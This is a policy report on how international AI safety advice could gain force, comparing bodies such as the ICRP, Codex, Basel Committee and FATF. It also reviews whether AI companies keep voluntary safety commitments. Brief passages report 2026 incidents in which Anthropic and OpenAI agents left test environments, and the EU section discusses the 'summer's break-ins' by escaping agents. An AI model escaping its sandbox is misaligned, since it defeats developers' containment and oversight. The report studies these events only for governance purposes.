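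The 1991 vote was already political before the trade agreement was concluded, although the draft named Codex, so delegates could anticipate the agreement's effect. The pattern continued in 2012, when Codex adopted limits for ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs leaner, by 69 votes to 67 (USDA, 2012). Food Safety News' *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork* reports that exporters wanted the standard partly because it would help them challenge other countries' bans. A two-vote majority is poor evidence of a scientific consensus, and a government that lost the vote has little reason to treat it as one.

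### Published grades for banking rules

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision began in 1974, after the failure of a German bank caused losses in several countries. Its charter gives its decisions no legal force. It has an advantage over the ICRP because its members are the central banks and supervisors that write or enforce banking rules at home. Their representatives spend months negotiating a text and then return to the institutions responsible for applying it.

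The committee's 1988 accord asked large international banks to hold capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses) equal to at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk. More than 100 countries eventually adopted some version. A foreign bank that wanted a branch in New York or London had to satisfy local officials that its own government supervised it properly, and adopting the accord was an easy way to show this. A 1999 study for the committee, led by Patricia Jackson, found that the average ratio at major banks in the leading economies rose from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996. The study could not determine how much of the rise the accord caused, since banks also faced market pressure to hold more capital.

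Countries that agreed on a text did not all apply it in the same way. In 2012 the Basel Committee began to review its members' rules and publish the results. Reviewers from other countries compare the national rules with the Basel text and give one of four grades, from "compliant" to "non-compliant". A country can correct its rules before the reviewers finish, and China, Brazil and Switzerland all did so in 2013. Most of the benefit of publishing grades may therefore come from the corrections countries make beforehand.

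The grades have had less influence on the largest economies. In December 2014 the EU received "materially non-compliant", the second-worst grade, partly because it exempted banks from holding capital against some risks in derivatives trades with ordinary companies. It kept the exemption when it revised its banking law ten years later. European officials considered the exemption good for European business, and no bank lost access to a foreign market because of the grade.

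A more serious failure was in the standard itself. The committee's second accord, of 2004, gave top-rated mortgage securities a risk weight of 20%, as American rules already did. For $100 million of them, a bank needed only

8% × 20% × $100 million = $1.6 million

in capital, compared with $8 million for an ordinary loan to a company with no credit rating. Many of these securities collapsed in value in 2007 and 2008, and banks in several countries turned out to have far too little capital. If every country adopts the same AI test, they will all share its faults too. An advisory body could reduce this danger by having a few laboratories use a different method on the same models and publishing any disagreement.

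### Lists that move money

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) puts much more pressure on governments. The G7 created it in 1989 to fight money laundering. More than 200 countries and territories have promised to follow its 40 recommendations, even though they are not a treaty, and in 2005 the UN Security Council strongly urged all states to follow them.

Assessors from other countries examine a country's laws and visit to see whether the laws work. They grade it on each of the 40 recommendations and on 11 results, such as whether the authorities confiscate criminals' money. A country that does badly usually gets a year to improve. If it does not improve enough, the task force may put it on a public "grey list" with an action plan and a timetable. The task force also has a separate black list, and asks other countries to take protective measures against the countries on it and, in the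 most serious cases, to restrict financial dealings with them.

The Financial Action Task Force does not fine countries on its grey list, but foreign banks make extra checks on payments to them or stop doing business there. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, used data on 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. It estimated that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP when a country was on the list.

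This very large estimate calls for caution because countries join the list when their institutions are weak, and weak institutions also deter investors. Kida and Paetzold tried to adjust for such differences, but no such adjustment is complete. A 2016 study of bank payment messages by Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki found a smaller effect on a different measure. Listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments from abroad, but the number they sent did not change.

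Governments want to avoid the list. The task force reported in 2022 that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and rules, up from 36% ten years earlier. But only 9% of countries were effective at preventing criminals from hiding behind companies, so passing laws was evidently much easier than making them work.

The burden has also fallen unevenly. A poor country may have few investigators and still have to build a system designed for a large financial centre, and when foreign banks withdraw, they hurt families who receive money from relatives abroad as well as criminals. A 2016 assessment gave the United States the lowest grade for its rules on who really owns a company, yet the country did not go on the list. Rich countries can be listed, as the United Arab Emirates was from 2022 to 2024. The task force accepted part of the criticism and decided in October 2024 to concentrate on richer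 countries and those with larger financial sectors, and to give the least developed countries more time.

### What made the advice effective, and what AI lacks

All five bodies had expertise that governments trusted. They differed in what happened to a government that disregarded it.

| Body | Binding rules that use its advice | Comparison that outsiders can see | Cost of staying out |
|---|---|---|---|
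| ICRP | Euratom directives and national law | National dose limits | Small for a large country |
| INSAG | A Euratom directive, in general terms | Very little | Small |
| Codex | The WTO agreement | Rulings in trade disputes | Possible tariffs |
| Basel Committee | EU and national banking law | Published grades | Distrust from foreign supervisors |
| FATF | National law | Published grades and lists | Less foreign money |

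These bodies are famous, and advisory groups that governments ignored might share some of their features, so comparisons within a single case are better evidence. Codex had the same kind of standards before and after 1995, but a binding agreement began referring to them that year. American reactors and radiography companies had the same legal dose limit, but doses fell more at reactors, where operators could see how they ranked. Reactor operators also had more money and staff, so the ranking was probably not the only cause.

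AI has some of the trusted expertise, in the UN's scientific panel and the International AI Safety Report, but no equivalent of the long studies of atomic bomb survivors that let the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) estimate the risk from a given dose of radiation. An advisory body can still make recommendations without certainty. The ICRP has to extrapolate its risk estimates at low doses, because roughly one in five Americans dies of a solid cancer anyway, and a few extra deaths from radiation would be undetectable among them. Governments adopted its dose limit despite this uncertainty. However, they could independently measure each worker's dose, whereas most evidence about frontier models still comes from their developers.

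No international agreement ties AI tests to binding law as the WTO agreement did for food standards. The EU has linked its Code of Practice to binding law, but only for models on its own market. If governments ever create a wider link, drafting will probably become much harder. An advisory body would benefit from settling its rules on voting, secrecy and conflicts of interest before then, while delegates have less to gain from bending them.

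Visible comparison between countries is the easiest condition to create, because only a few need to be willing. Bank supervisors review one another's rules and publish grades, but governments do not yet do this for frontier AI. Qiao and colleagues compared 24 countries, but theirs was a research study, with no procedure for governments to correct their rules before publication. An advisory body could start with countries that volunteer, and grade both what the law requires and what happens in practice, such as whether an evaluator received the model before release.

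The penalty for staying out is the hardest condition to reproduce. The grey list works because most countries need foreign banks more than those banks need them. Frontier AI reverses this, because the United States and China build the models that other countries want. A poor country without a developer would be easy to punish but has almost nothing to change. Large powers also held out in the older cases. The United States has kept its own radiation limit for 35 years, and Europe kept its beef ban despite the tariffs. Pressure on companies might work better than pressure on their governments, because OpenAI and Z.AI need foreign customers even if the governments can do without foreign approval.

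## How can a recommendation on AI safety enter national law and contracts?

A recommendation can gain force through national law or contracts, because a developer that wants foreign customers has to obey the laws of their countries and accept at least some of their contract terms. Legislatures rarely copy an advisory text word for word. More often, a law already contains a phrase such as "state of the art" or "international standards", and a regulator, an auditor or the developer itself uses the recommendation to decide what that phrase requires.

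### Two ways to show compliance in the EU

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The Act does not name any. If an advisory body published a good protocol and laboratories used it, the European Commission could point to it when a developer had done something weaker. The developer could reply that its own method was just as good. Developers can avoid that argument by following a code of practice or, once one exists, a harmonised standard.

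| | Code of practice | Harmonised standard |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | Independent chairs, for the 2025 Code | A European standards organisation, at the Commission's request |
| How it takes effect | The Commission and member states judge it adequate. | The Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. |
| What a developer gains | A recognised way to demonstrate compliance | A legal presumption that it complies with the duties the standard covers |
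| Status for frontier models | In use | None yet |
| How an advisory body's text could get in | The drafters copy it when they revise the Code. | ISO and IEC adopt it, and the European organisations then take over their standard. |

In a dispute, a developer that has followed the Code has good evidence of compliance, but the Commission can still find that it broke the Act. If the developer has followed a harmonised standard, the Commission has to overcome the presumption that it complied. The overdue European standards for high-risk systems would not help in such a dispute. The EU has since postponed the rules they support to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

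A company may use neither route if it can show the European Commission that it complies by another adequate means. Meta chose this option when it refused to sign the Code in July 2025. The Commission warns in its guidelines that such companies may receive more requests for information. The Act also requires the Commission to consider a company's commitments under the Code when setting a fine. The Commission reports that most of the relevant developers have signed the Code.

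### What the Commission can enforce

The Commission has had power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes escalating powers, starting with requests for documents. Even at this stage, the Commission can fine a company for incomplete or misleading answers. It can also demand access to a model, require the company to reduce a risk, and order it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million.

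In the first large case, which concerns the summer's break-ins, the Commission's public position on 6 December was that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or January.

Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the break-ins at all, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* reported in October (Constantin, 2026). The Act exempts research and testing, except tests in real-world conditions, which it defines as trials of a system for its intended purpose. That definition hardly describes an agent that escapes. According to Stanciuc, the Commission could instead treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the Act does not cover the break-ins,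 a recommendation about internal testing would have much less legal support in Europe than one about release, even though the Code covers both.

Europe also has an official advisory body that can prompt enforcement. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts that recently held its first meeting and is separate from the UN panel. Under the Act, the Scientific Panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model it suspects of posing a concrete risk across the EU. An international body cannot send these alerts, but the Scientific Panel could use that body's findings in one.

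### American states and the developer's own promise

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, the developer's approach to national and international standards, industry best practices, and the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risk (Mayer Brown, 2025). The developer does not have to adopt any of these. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill prescribes no particular standards and requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage such risks. A developer could therefore write that it had read an advisory body's protocol and decided not to follow it.

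But a developer also has to comply with the framework it publishes. If it promises there to follow the protocol, it can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of that promise. It can change the framework but must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. A recommendation can therefore become binding on a developer in California without legislators voting on it, for as long as the developer keeps it in the framework.

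A new Illinois law will require frontier developers to undergo yearly independent audits. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the governor signed it on 6 July 2026 and that no other state had required such audits before. The duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin on 1 January 2028.

The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, would bar the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other and bar payment that depends on the audit's result. The auditor would see unredacted documents and report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law. The audit covers the company's procedures, so a developer could pass it without any outsider having tested its model. The bill would also require a release report to state how far third-party evaluators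 were involved, but a developer could lawfully report that they were not involved at all.

Another provision in the Illinois bill would let a developer comply by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated. Once a developer chose that route, failing to meet the document's standards would violate Illinois law, so federal guidance that is otherwise voluntary could become binding on that developer. But to qualify, the document would have to require outside audits and incident reports at least roughly as demanding as the state's own, so guidance on testing methods alone would not be enough.

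Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that California, New York and Illinois have together created a de facto national standard, because frontier developers operate across the country. The three laws do set such a standard for paperwork, but they let developers choose most of the limits on risk themselves.

### Congress and pre-emption

Congress could override these state laws, which is known as pre-emption, and has argued about doing so for more than a year. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a narrower attempt in June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would suspend for three years state laws on the development of AI models. IAPP's *A view from DC* notes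 that the draft relied on private audits after training and gave the government no veto over a release.

The two representatives introduced a stronger bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would require large developers to incorporate "widely-accepted national, international, and industry approaches" in their frameworks, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). That wording suits an advisory body better than the state laws' "international standards", because a recommendation could be a widely accepted approach without being a formal standard.

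A new Commerce Department official would also have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks, and could copy a recommended protocol into those requirements. The largest developers would need a licensed private verifier to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its development, release or internal use for 45 days under a provisional order and 90 days under a final one.

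The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on frontier AI transparency, auditing and incident reporting. An advisory body would then have to persuade one federal official instead of several state legislatures. If that official refused, no state could try the idea before the federal government did.

None of this is law. Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, create a power to block unsafe models and include its own override of state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). As of mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Congress had apparently passed no frontier safety law by early December, so the state laws remain in force.

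### South Korea's ministry and China's technical standards

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 requires companies whose models exceed a training compute threshold to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each model's life, and to send the results to the science ministry. The ministry sets out in a notice how companies must do this. An advisory body's protocol could enter Korean law through that notice, without a new vote in parliament.

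The duty is narrow because the government set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and added further conditions. When the law took effect, officials acknowledged that no model in the world yet met the test. The maximum fine for ignoring an order to correct a breach is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. An order to suspend a service would worry a large developer far more than the fine.

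China relies more on technical standards. Its mandatory national standards carry the letters GB, and its recommended ones carry GB/T. Companies can still have practical reasons to follow a recommended standard. In February 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published security requirements for generative AI services as a non-binding technical document. Companies had to register public chatbots with the internet regulator, and they used the document to prepare the required safety assessment. It later became a recommended national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025.

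The 2024 document set specific requirements. For example, human reviewers had to check the answers to at least 1,000 questions drawn from a test bank, and at least 90% of the answers had to be acceptable. But most of the 31 risks it lists concern content, such as political subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy. TC260's broader AI Safety Governance Framework discusses loss of control and help with weapons, but only as guidance. So China has a working way to turn technical documents into regulatory practice, but has used it mainly for purposes other than frontier safety.

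International texts can follow the same route. China has adopted ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, as a recommended national standard. If an advisory body got its protocol into an ISO/IEC standard, there would be a reasonable chance that China would adopt that too, although the regulator would decide how much weight to give it.

### The trade rule on international standards

The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade gives force to voluntary standards for products in general, as another WTO agreement did for Codex standards. Article 2.4 requires governments to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. Under Article 2.5, if a regulation follows such a standard and protects, for instance, safety or national security, the WTO presumes that it is not an unnecessary obstacle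 to trade. A country that complains has to prove otherwise.

The WTO Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade defines an international body as one whose membership is open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members. It names no standard-setting organisation, unlike the WTO agreement on food safety, which names Codex. In 2000 the WTO committee on technical barriers to trade added six principles for making international standards: transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, relevance, coherence, and attention to developing countries.

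The WTO's appeal judges applied the membership test strictly in 2012, in a dispute between Mexico and the United States over "dolphin-safe" labels on tuna. Mexico relied on a definition from a regional agreement on dolphin conservation. The judges held that the definition was not an international standard, because a new country could join the agreement only if the existing parties agreed to invite it. They also said that setting standards need not be a body's main work, so a body new to standard-setting could still qualify.

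An advisory body of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity would probably fail this test, however good its protocol. A body open to all WTO member governments could pass if others recognised its work on standards and it followed the six principles.

Handing the text to an existing organisation is easier. The joint ISO and IEC committee that oversees SC 42 lets approved outside organisations submit a finished specification directly to an international vote. The OpenDocument format for office files became an ISO/IEC standard this way in 2006. An advisory body could write the protocol quickly, publish it under its own name, and seek formal status later.

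Even then, the trade rule would have limited effect. It applies to goods, such as a medical scanner that contains AI. A model that customers use over the internet looks more like a service, and the WTO's services agreement has a weaker rule on international standards. The WTO's appeals body has also lacked the judges to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses a case can often stall by appealing. The rule could encourage countries to base product tests on a common protocol, but would rarely force them to.

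### Procurement, insurance, certification and customers' contracts

Buyers and insurers can impose conditions without waiting for a legislature. Many already do so for AI, but their conditions rarely cover the dangers that a frontier safety protocol addresses.

| Route | What is in use | Frontier safety terms |
|---|---|---|
| Public procurement | Model clauses in the EU and terms on language models in the United States | Mostly proposed |
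| Insurance | Cover that depends on audits of AI agents, and exclusions for generative AI | In limited use for agents, and little sign of them for catastrophic harm |
| Certification | Certificates for a company's management of AI | No established certificate for the safety of a frontier model |
| Customers' contracts | Terms on security, privacy and permitted use | Mostly proposed |

Governments can change what they buy faster than they can change the law. In December 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to include terms on truthfulness and ideological neutrality in contracts for language models. Those terms have little to do with catastrophic risk, but agencies could use contracts in the same way to require an evaluator's report. The EU's model contract clauses for AI, which a group of public buyers updated in March 2025, are voluntary and designed mainly for high-risk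 systems. In South Korea, public bodies that use high-impact AI must give preference to products with a safety certification.

An advisory body's text would be at a disadvantage in American procurement. A 1995 law directs federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards where practical, and government policy expects the organisations that write them to be open and balanced and to allow appeals. A recommendation from a panel of experts isn't a standard of this kind, although an agency could still put what the panel recommends into a contract in its own words.

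Some insurers have begun to link cover to testing. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, launched a standard for AI agents in 2025 and ties insurance to audits against it. Other insurers have moved away from covering AI, and since January 2026 they have been able to use standard American policy wording that excludes harm from generative AI.

An insurer has less financial reason than the public to prevent a catastrophe, because its policy limits how much it pays. Suppose an independent evaluation costs $2 million and halves a 1 in 1,000 chance that a model causes $50 billion of damage. The evaluation reduces society's expected losses by $25 million. An insurer whose policy pays at most $500 million reduces its own expected losses by only $250,000, so it would not offer a discount large enough to pay for the evaluation. A law that required developers to carry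 much more cover would change this, but insurers might then refuse to provide it.

Certificates are common but easy to misread. For example, Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certification, which covers the company's procedures, not the danger of any particular model. A buyer who wants to know about the model itself needs a test report on the version it is buying.

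A large customer, such as a bank or a cloud company, could ask for that report in its contract. A right to stop paying or to leave the contract would be a more useful remedy than damages. If the developer skipped the evaluation and nothing went wrong, the customer would struggle to show any loss and might recover very little. Small customers usually have to accept the developer's standard terms, so this route depends on a few buyers with bargaining power.

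### Independent evaluation before release in three legal systems

Suppose an advisory body recommends that an independent evaluator test every frontier model for 30 working days before release. An American developer with $5 billion in yearly revenue has signed the EU Code and plans to release a model in Europe, the United States and South Korea in March 2028. The model exceeds the compute thresholds in all three places, and the laws have not changed since the end of 2026.

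| | Where it binds | Where it persuades | Where it has no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | The Code already requires independent evaluation, with exceptions. If the company skips it without a valid exception, it needs another way to show compliance with the Act. | The AI Office could cite the 30 days if the company gave the evaluator only three. | The Act would not stop the release just because the company ignored the recommendation. |
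| United States | If the company's published framework promises the 30 days, California, New York and Illinois can enforce the promise. | The company must describe its approach to standards and outside assessment, which may prompt questions from customers and reporters. | If the framework makes no such promise, the company may release the model without an independent evaluation. |
| South Korea | The company must assess the risks and report the results if the model meets the law's other conditions. The ministry could add the evaluator and the 30 days to its notice. | Until then, the ministry could use the recommendation as a guide when it reads the company's report. | The Act itself does not require an independent evaluator. |

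If the company wants to release early, it can most easily do so in the United States by first amending its framework and publishing its reasons. In Europe, it could claim that it had searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. The advisory body could weaken that excuse by publishing a list of qualified evaluators and when they are available.

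## Do AI companies keep voluntary safety commitments?

Studies since 2023 suggest that the largest companies usually publish the documents they promised, although some did so late and others never did. It is much harder to find out whether they keep their promises about security or internal use. Several have also weakened commitments to pause. California can enforce the promises in a developer's safety framework, but most voluntary commitments have no penalty for breaking them.

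### The White House commitments of 2023

Fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in 2024. They promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks and protect unreleased model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answers them using what each company had published by the end of 2024. A company got a point on a question if its own documents showed that it had taken the action described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 76%, compared with about half expected from random guessing, and the whole team settled the rest.

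The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. They averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. The best result, 92% for labelling AI-generated sound and images, overstates their performance because half the companies made no such models and mostly got the points automatically. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had arrangements to share non-public information with the government.

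A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Only Anthropic, for example, described a programme for detecting insider threats. If nine other companies had one but didn't disclose it, they would still score zero on that question. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish evidence, and companies have good reasons to keep some security details secret. But for each of the three questions on weight security, at least one company published enough to satisfy it, so the others could probably disclose more without helping anyone steal the weights.

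Because the commitment was vaguely worded, Meta got the point for protecting children by working with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company has kept them. They also suggest that companies publish a progress report, for instance after six months.

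### Who published a framework after Seoul

The Seoul signatories' promise to publish a safety framework is easier to check. The frameworks were due before the Paris AI summit, and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives the deadline as 10 February 2025. Nine days later, The Midas Project (2025), a non-profit that monitors AI companies' policies, announced that most of the 16 original signatories, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had not met every part of the promise.

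By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework, according to METR. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Of the other two, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The total was still 12 in September 2026. An independent review that collected evidence until June 2026 found that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had still not published its own framework.

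Not all 12 frameworks resulted from the Seoul summit, since Anthropic published its first one eight months earlier. The frameworks also differ a lot in substance. METR found that nine set conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the same 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "may consider". Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the standard is demanding for an industry as young as frontier AI. But a company that matched its best competitor on each criterion would score 54%, so companies could close much of the gap without new science. SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, disclosed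 that it had helped to write the framework that came third, from the Emirati company G42.

A company that publishes a good safety framework may not follow it. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Grok 4 also exceeded the specific cyber capability thresholds in xAI's draft framework, and the final version, published in August, no longer contained those thresholds.

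### The 2026 ratings

The best-known rating of AI companies is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). For the summer edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents, benchmark results and an optional company survey. The published grades are averages of the experts' grades. This table shows the overall grades and those for two of the six areas. "Existential safety" covers how companies prepare for AI that could threaten humanity's survival.

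| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | B- | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | Not rated | F | D- | F |

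A common objection is that such ratings measure disclosure more than safety. Ten of the 37 indicators are explicitly about sharing information, and the experts can grade the other areas only on evidence they can find. The table offers some support for the objection, since no company has a better information-sharing grade than any company ranked above it overall. But careful companies may also be more open, which would produce the same pattern.

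Comparing the grades with accidents would be a better test, but the data do not exist. The two companies with the highest grades, Anthropic and OpenAI, both disclosed in 2026 that their agents had left test environments. The grades may be a poor guide to safety, or these companies may run riskier tests than the others and be more willing to report what goes wrong. Nobody has a reliable count of such incidents at the companies with an F. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns against treating the scores as certificates of how safely a model performs in use.

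Ratings also depend on what the raters count. Stelling and colleagues put Meta just above Google DeepMind, by 21% to 20%, because they scored only the text of the frameworks. The Future of Life Institute, which considers much more than the text, puts Google DeepMind well ahead. The institute also campaigns for strict limits on AI, and it keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much the experts disagreed. An advisory body that rated companies could publish the individual grades without the graders' names.

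### Reports on the Hiroshima code

The G7 countries agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023, during Japan's presidency. Its 11 actions cover subjects such as risk assessment and incident reporting. Since February 2025, the OECD has invited organisations to answer a common set of questions about how they carry out these actions, and it publishes the answers. The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI took part.

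In May 2026 the OECD launched a simpler version of the questions, and more than 50 organisations pledged to use it. The launch list (OECD, 2026) includes OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI, but also a preparatory school, so the total is a poor measure of participation by frontier developers. Anthropic, Meta and xAI were not on the list, though organisations can submit a report at any time. Reports that arrived by 1 September 2026 will go into the OECD's next review.

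Readers can use the reports to compare how companies say they work, such as whether they use outside testers or have a procedure for incidents. The comparison is rough because some organisations in the first round described a single model and others the whole company, and some marked questions as "not applicable", as Observatorio Global UDLAP notes. The reports also do not show how well a procedure works. Two companies could truthfully write that they test their models against attackers, even if one spent a day on it and the other three months. The OECD lists the participants on its website but stresses that this is not an endorsement or certification, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*.

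### Why Anthropic dropped its pause commitment

Anthropic's first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, was the template for many others. It committed the company to pause if a model reached a dangerous level of ability before adequate safeguards were ready. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced it with a version that has no such general commitment.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

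- Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but that did not prove they were dangerous, and longer studies ended only after more powerful models had come out.
- Governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped.
- One company could probably not achieve the strictest safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND had described the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

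The prisoner's dilemma described earlier underlies these reasons. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Most of the policy's commitments to delay therefore depend on what competitors do. They apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace the company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

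| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. | It will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. |
| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument. | It will match or exceed their level of protection, and delay until it does. |
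| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost. | It will make a significant effort to match it, but may not delay. |
| A competitor is close behind, and its safety is poor or unknown. | It makes no commitment to delay, but says it would "strongly consider" pausing. |

A race is most dangerous in the last situation, which may also be the most common. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. If every developer waited for strong evidence that the others were being careful, perhaps none would ever slow down. An advisory body could help by having independent evaluators assess all the developers in the same way, which would give each of them some of the evidence it says it needs.

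Critics were angry partly because they had understood the old commitment as firm. One wrote that Anthropic staff had told him on "more than a dozen occasions" that the policy bound the company. He was replying to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post in which an Anthropic employee points out that the company had always been able to revise the policy. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some observers now consider all such commitments by AI companies worthless.

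Williams and Freund's analysis for GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, is more mixed. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use its decision as an excuse. They also argue that a company that blames a collective problem should push harder for regulation. But the old policy already had an escape clause, in a footnote, for cases where competitors did not take similar precautions. It also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since that could trigger a costly pause. Williams and Freund conclude that admitting the limits is better than leaving in place a promise the company would not follow.

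Their conclusion is reasonable as a judgment about honesty, but it weakens the case for relying on voluntary pauses, because a company can keep a promise for years while it demands little and drop it before it requires a major sacrifice. Anthropic did keep some demanding promises. It introduced stronger protections against help with chemical and biological weapons in May 2025, as its policy required, and the new version of the policy commits it to maintain them whatever its competitors do. It also now publishes a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including some that only its staff can use.

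### Changes at other companies

The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some companies made their pledges depend on what competitors do. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that competition spreads such changes, because when one company lowers its standards, the others have a commercial reason to follow. This is plausible, and Anthropic's explanation supports it, but the timing alone doesn't show whether the changes were caused by competition or by something else, such as tests that turned out not to work.

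Some changes are easy to miss. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of seven developers' frameworks, commitment by commitment. Of 306 significant changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to a less prominent or non-binding text. Google DeepMind, for instance, had defined one threshold partly by the example of AI research going twice as fast as in 2020–2024. The new version has only the phrase "substantially accelerating from historical rates", and the company said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its thresholds. OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access". Its next version kept only an optional clause on outside evaluation, and OpenAI did not include this among the 12 changes it listed.

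Companies often explained their revisions only in general terms. Where a company published some account of what it had changed, 64% of the significant changes were not clearly identifiable from it. The figure falls to 30% if a mention of the general subject is enough to identify a change. Under the stricter standard, 70% of the changes that weakened commitments were not clearly identifiable, compared with 52% of those that strengthened them.

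The 75% figure leaves out 173 new commitments, a third of them from Meta. If these count as improvements, slightly under half of all the changes weakened the frameworks. The method also gives a small wording change the same weight as the loss of a pause commitment. Claude models did much of the coding, and no second person checked it independently of Zhu.

California and the EU require companies to explain changes to their frameworks, but neither requires a list of every changed commitment. Zhu proposes such a list, and an advisory body could easily design one. Each commitment would have a permanent number, and each revision would show the old wording, the new wording and whether the company considers the new one stricter. Readers could then dispute the company's judgement without having to find the change themselves.

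### What an outsider can check

Promises differ greatly in how well the public can check them.

| Promise | What an outsider can check | What needs inside access |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | The text and its date | Whether staff follow it |
| Test before release | Whether a report came out by the release date | Whether the report includes all the results, and how hard the testers tried |
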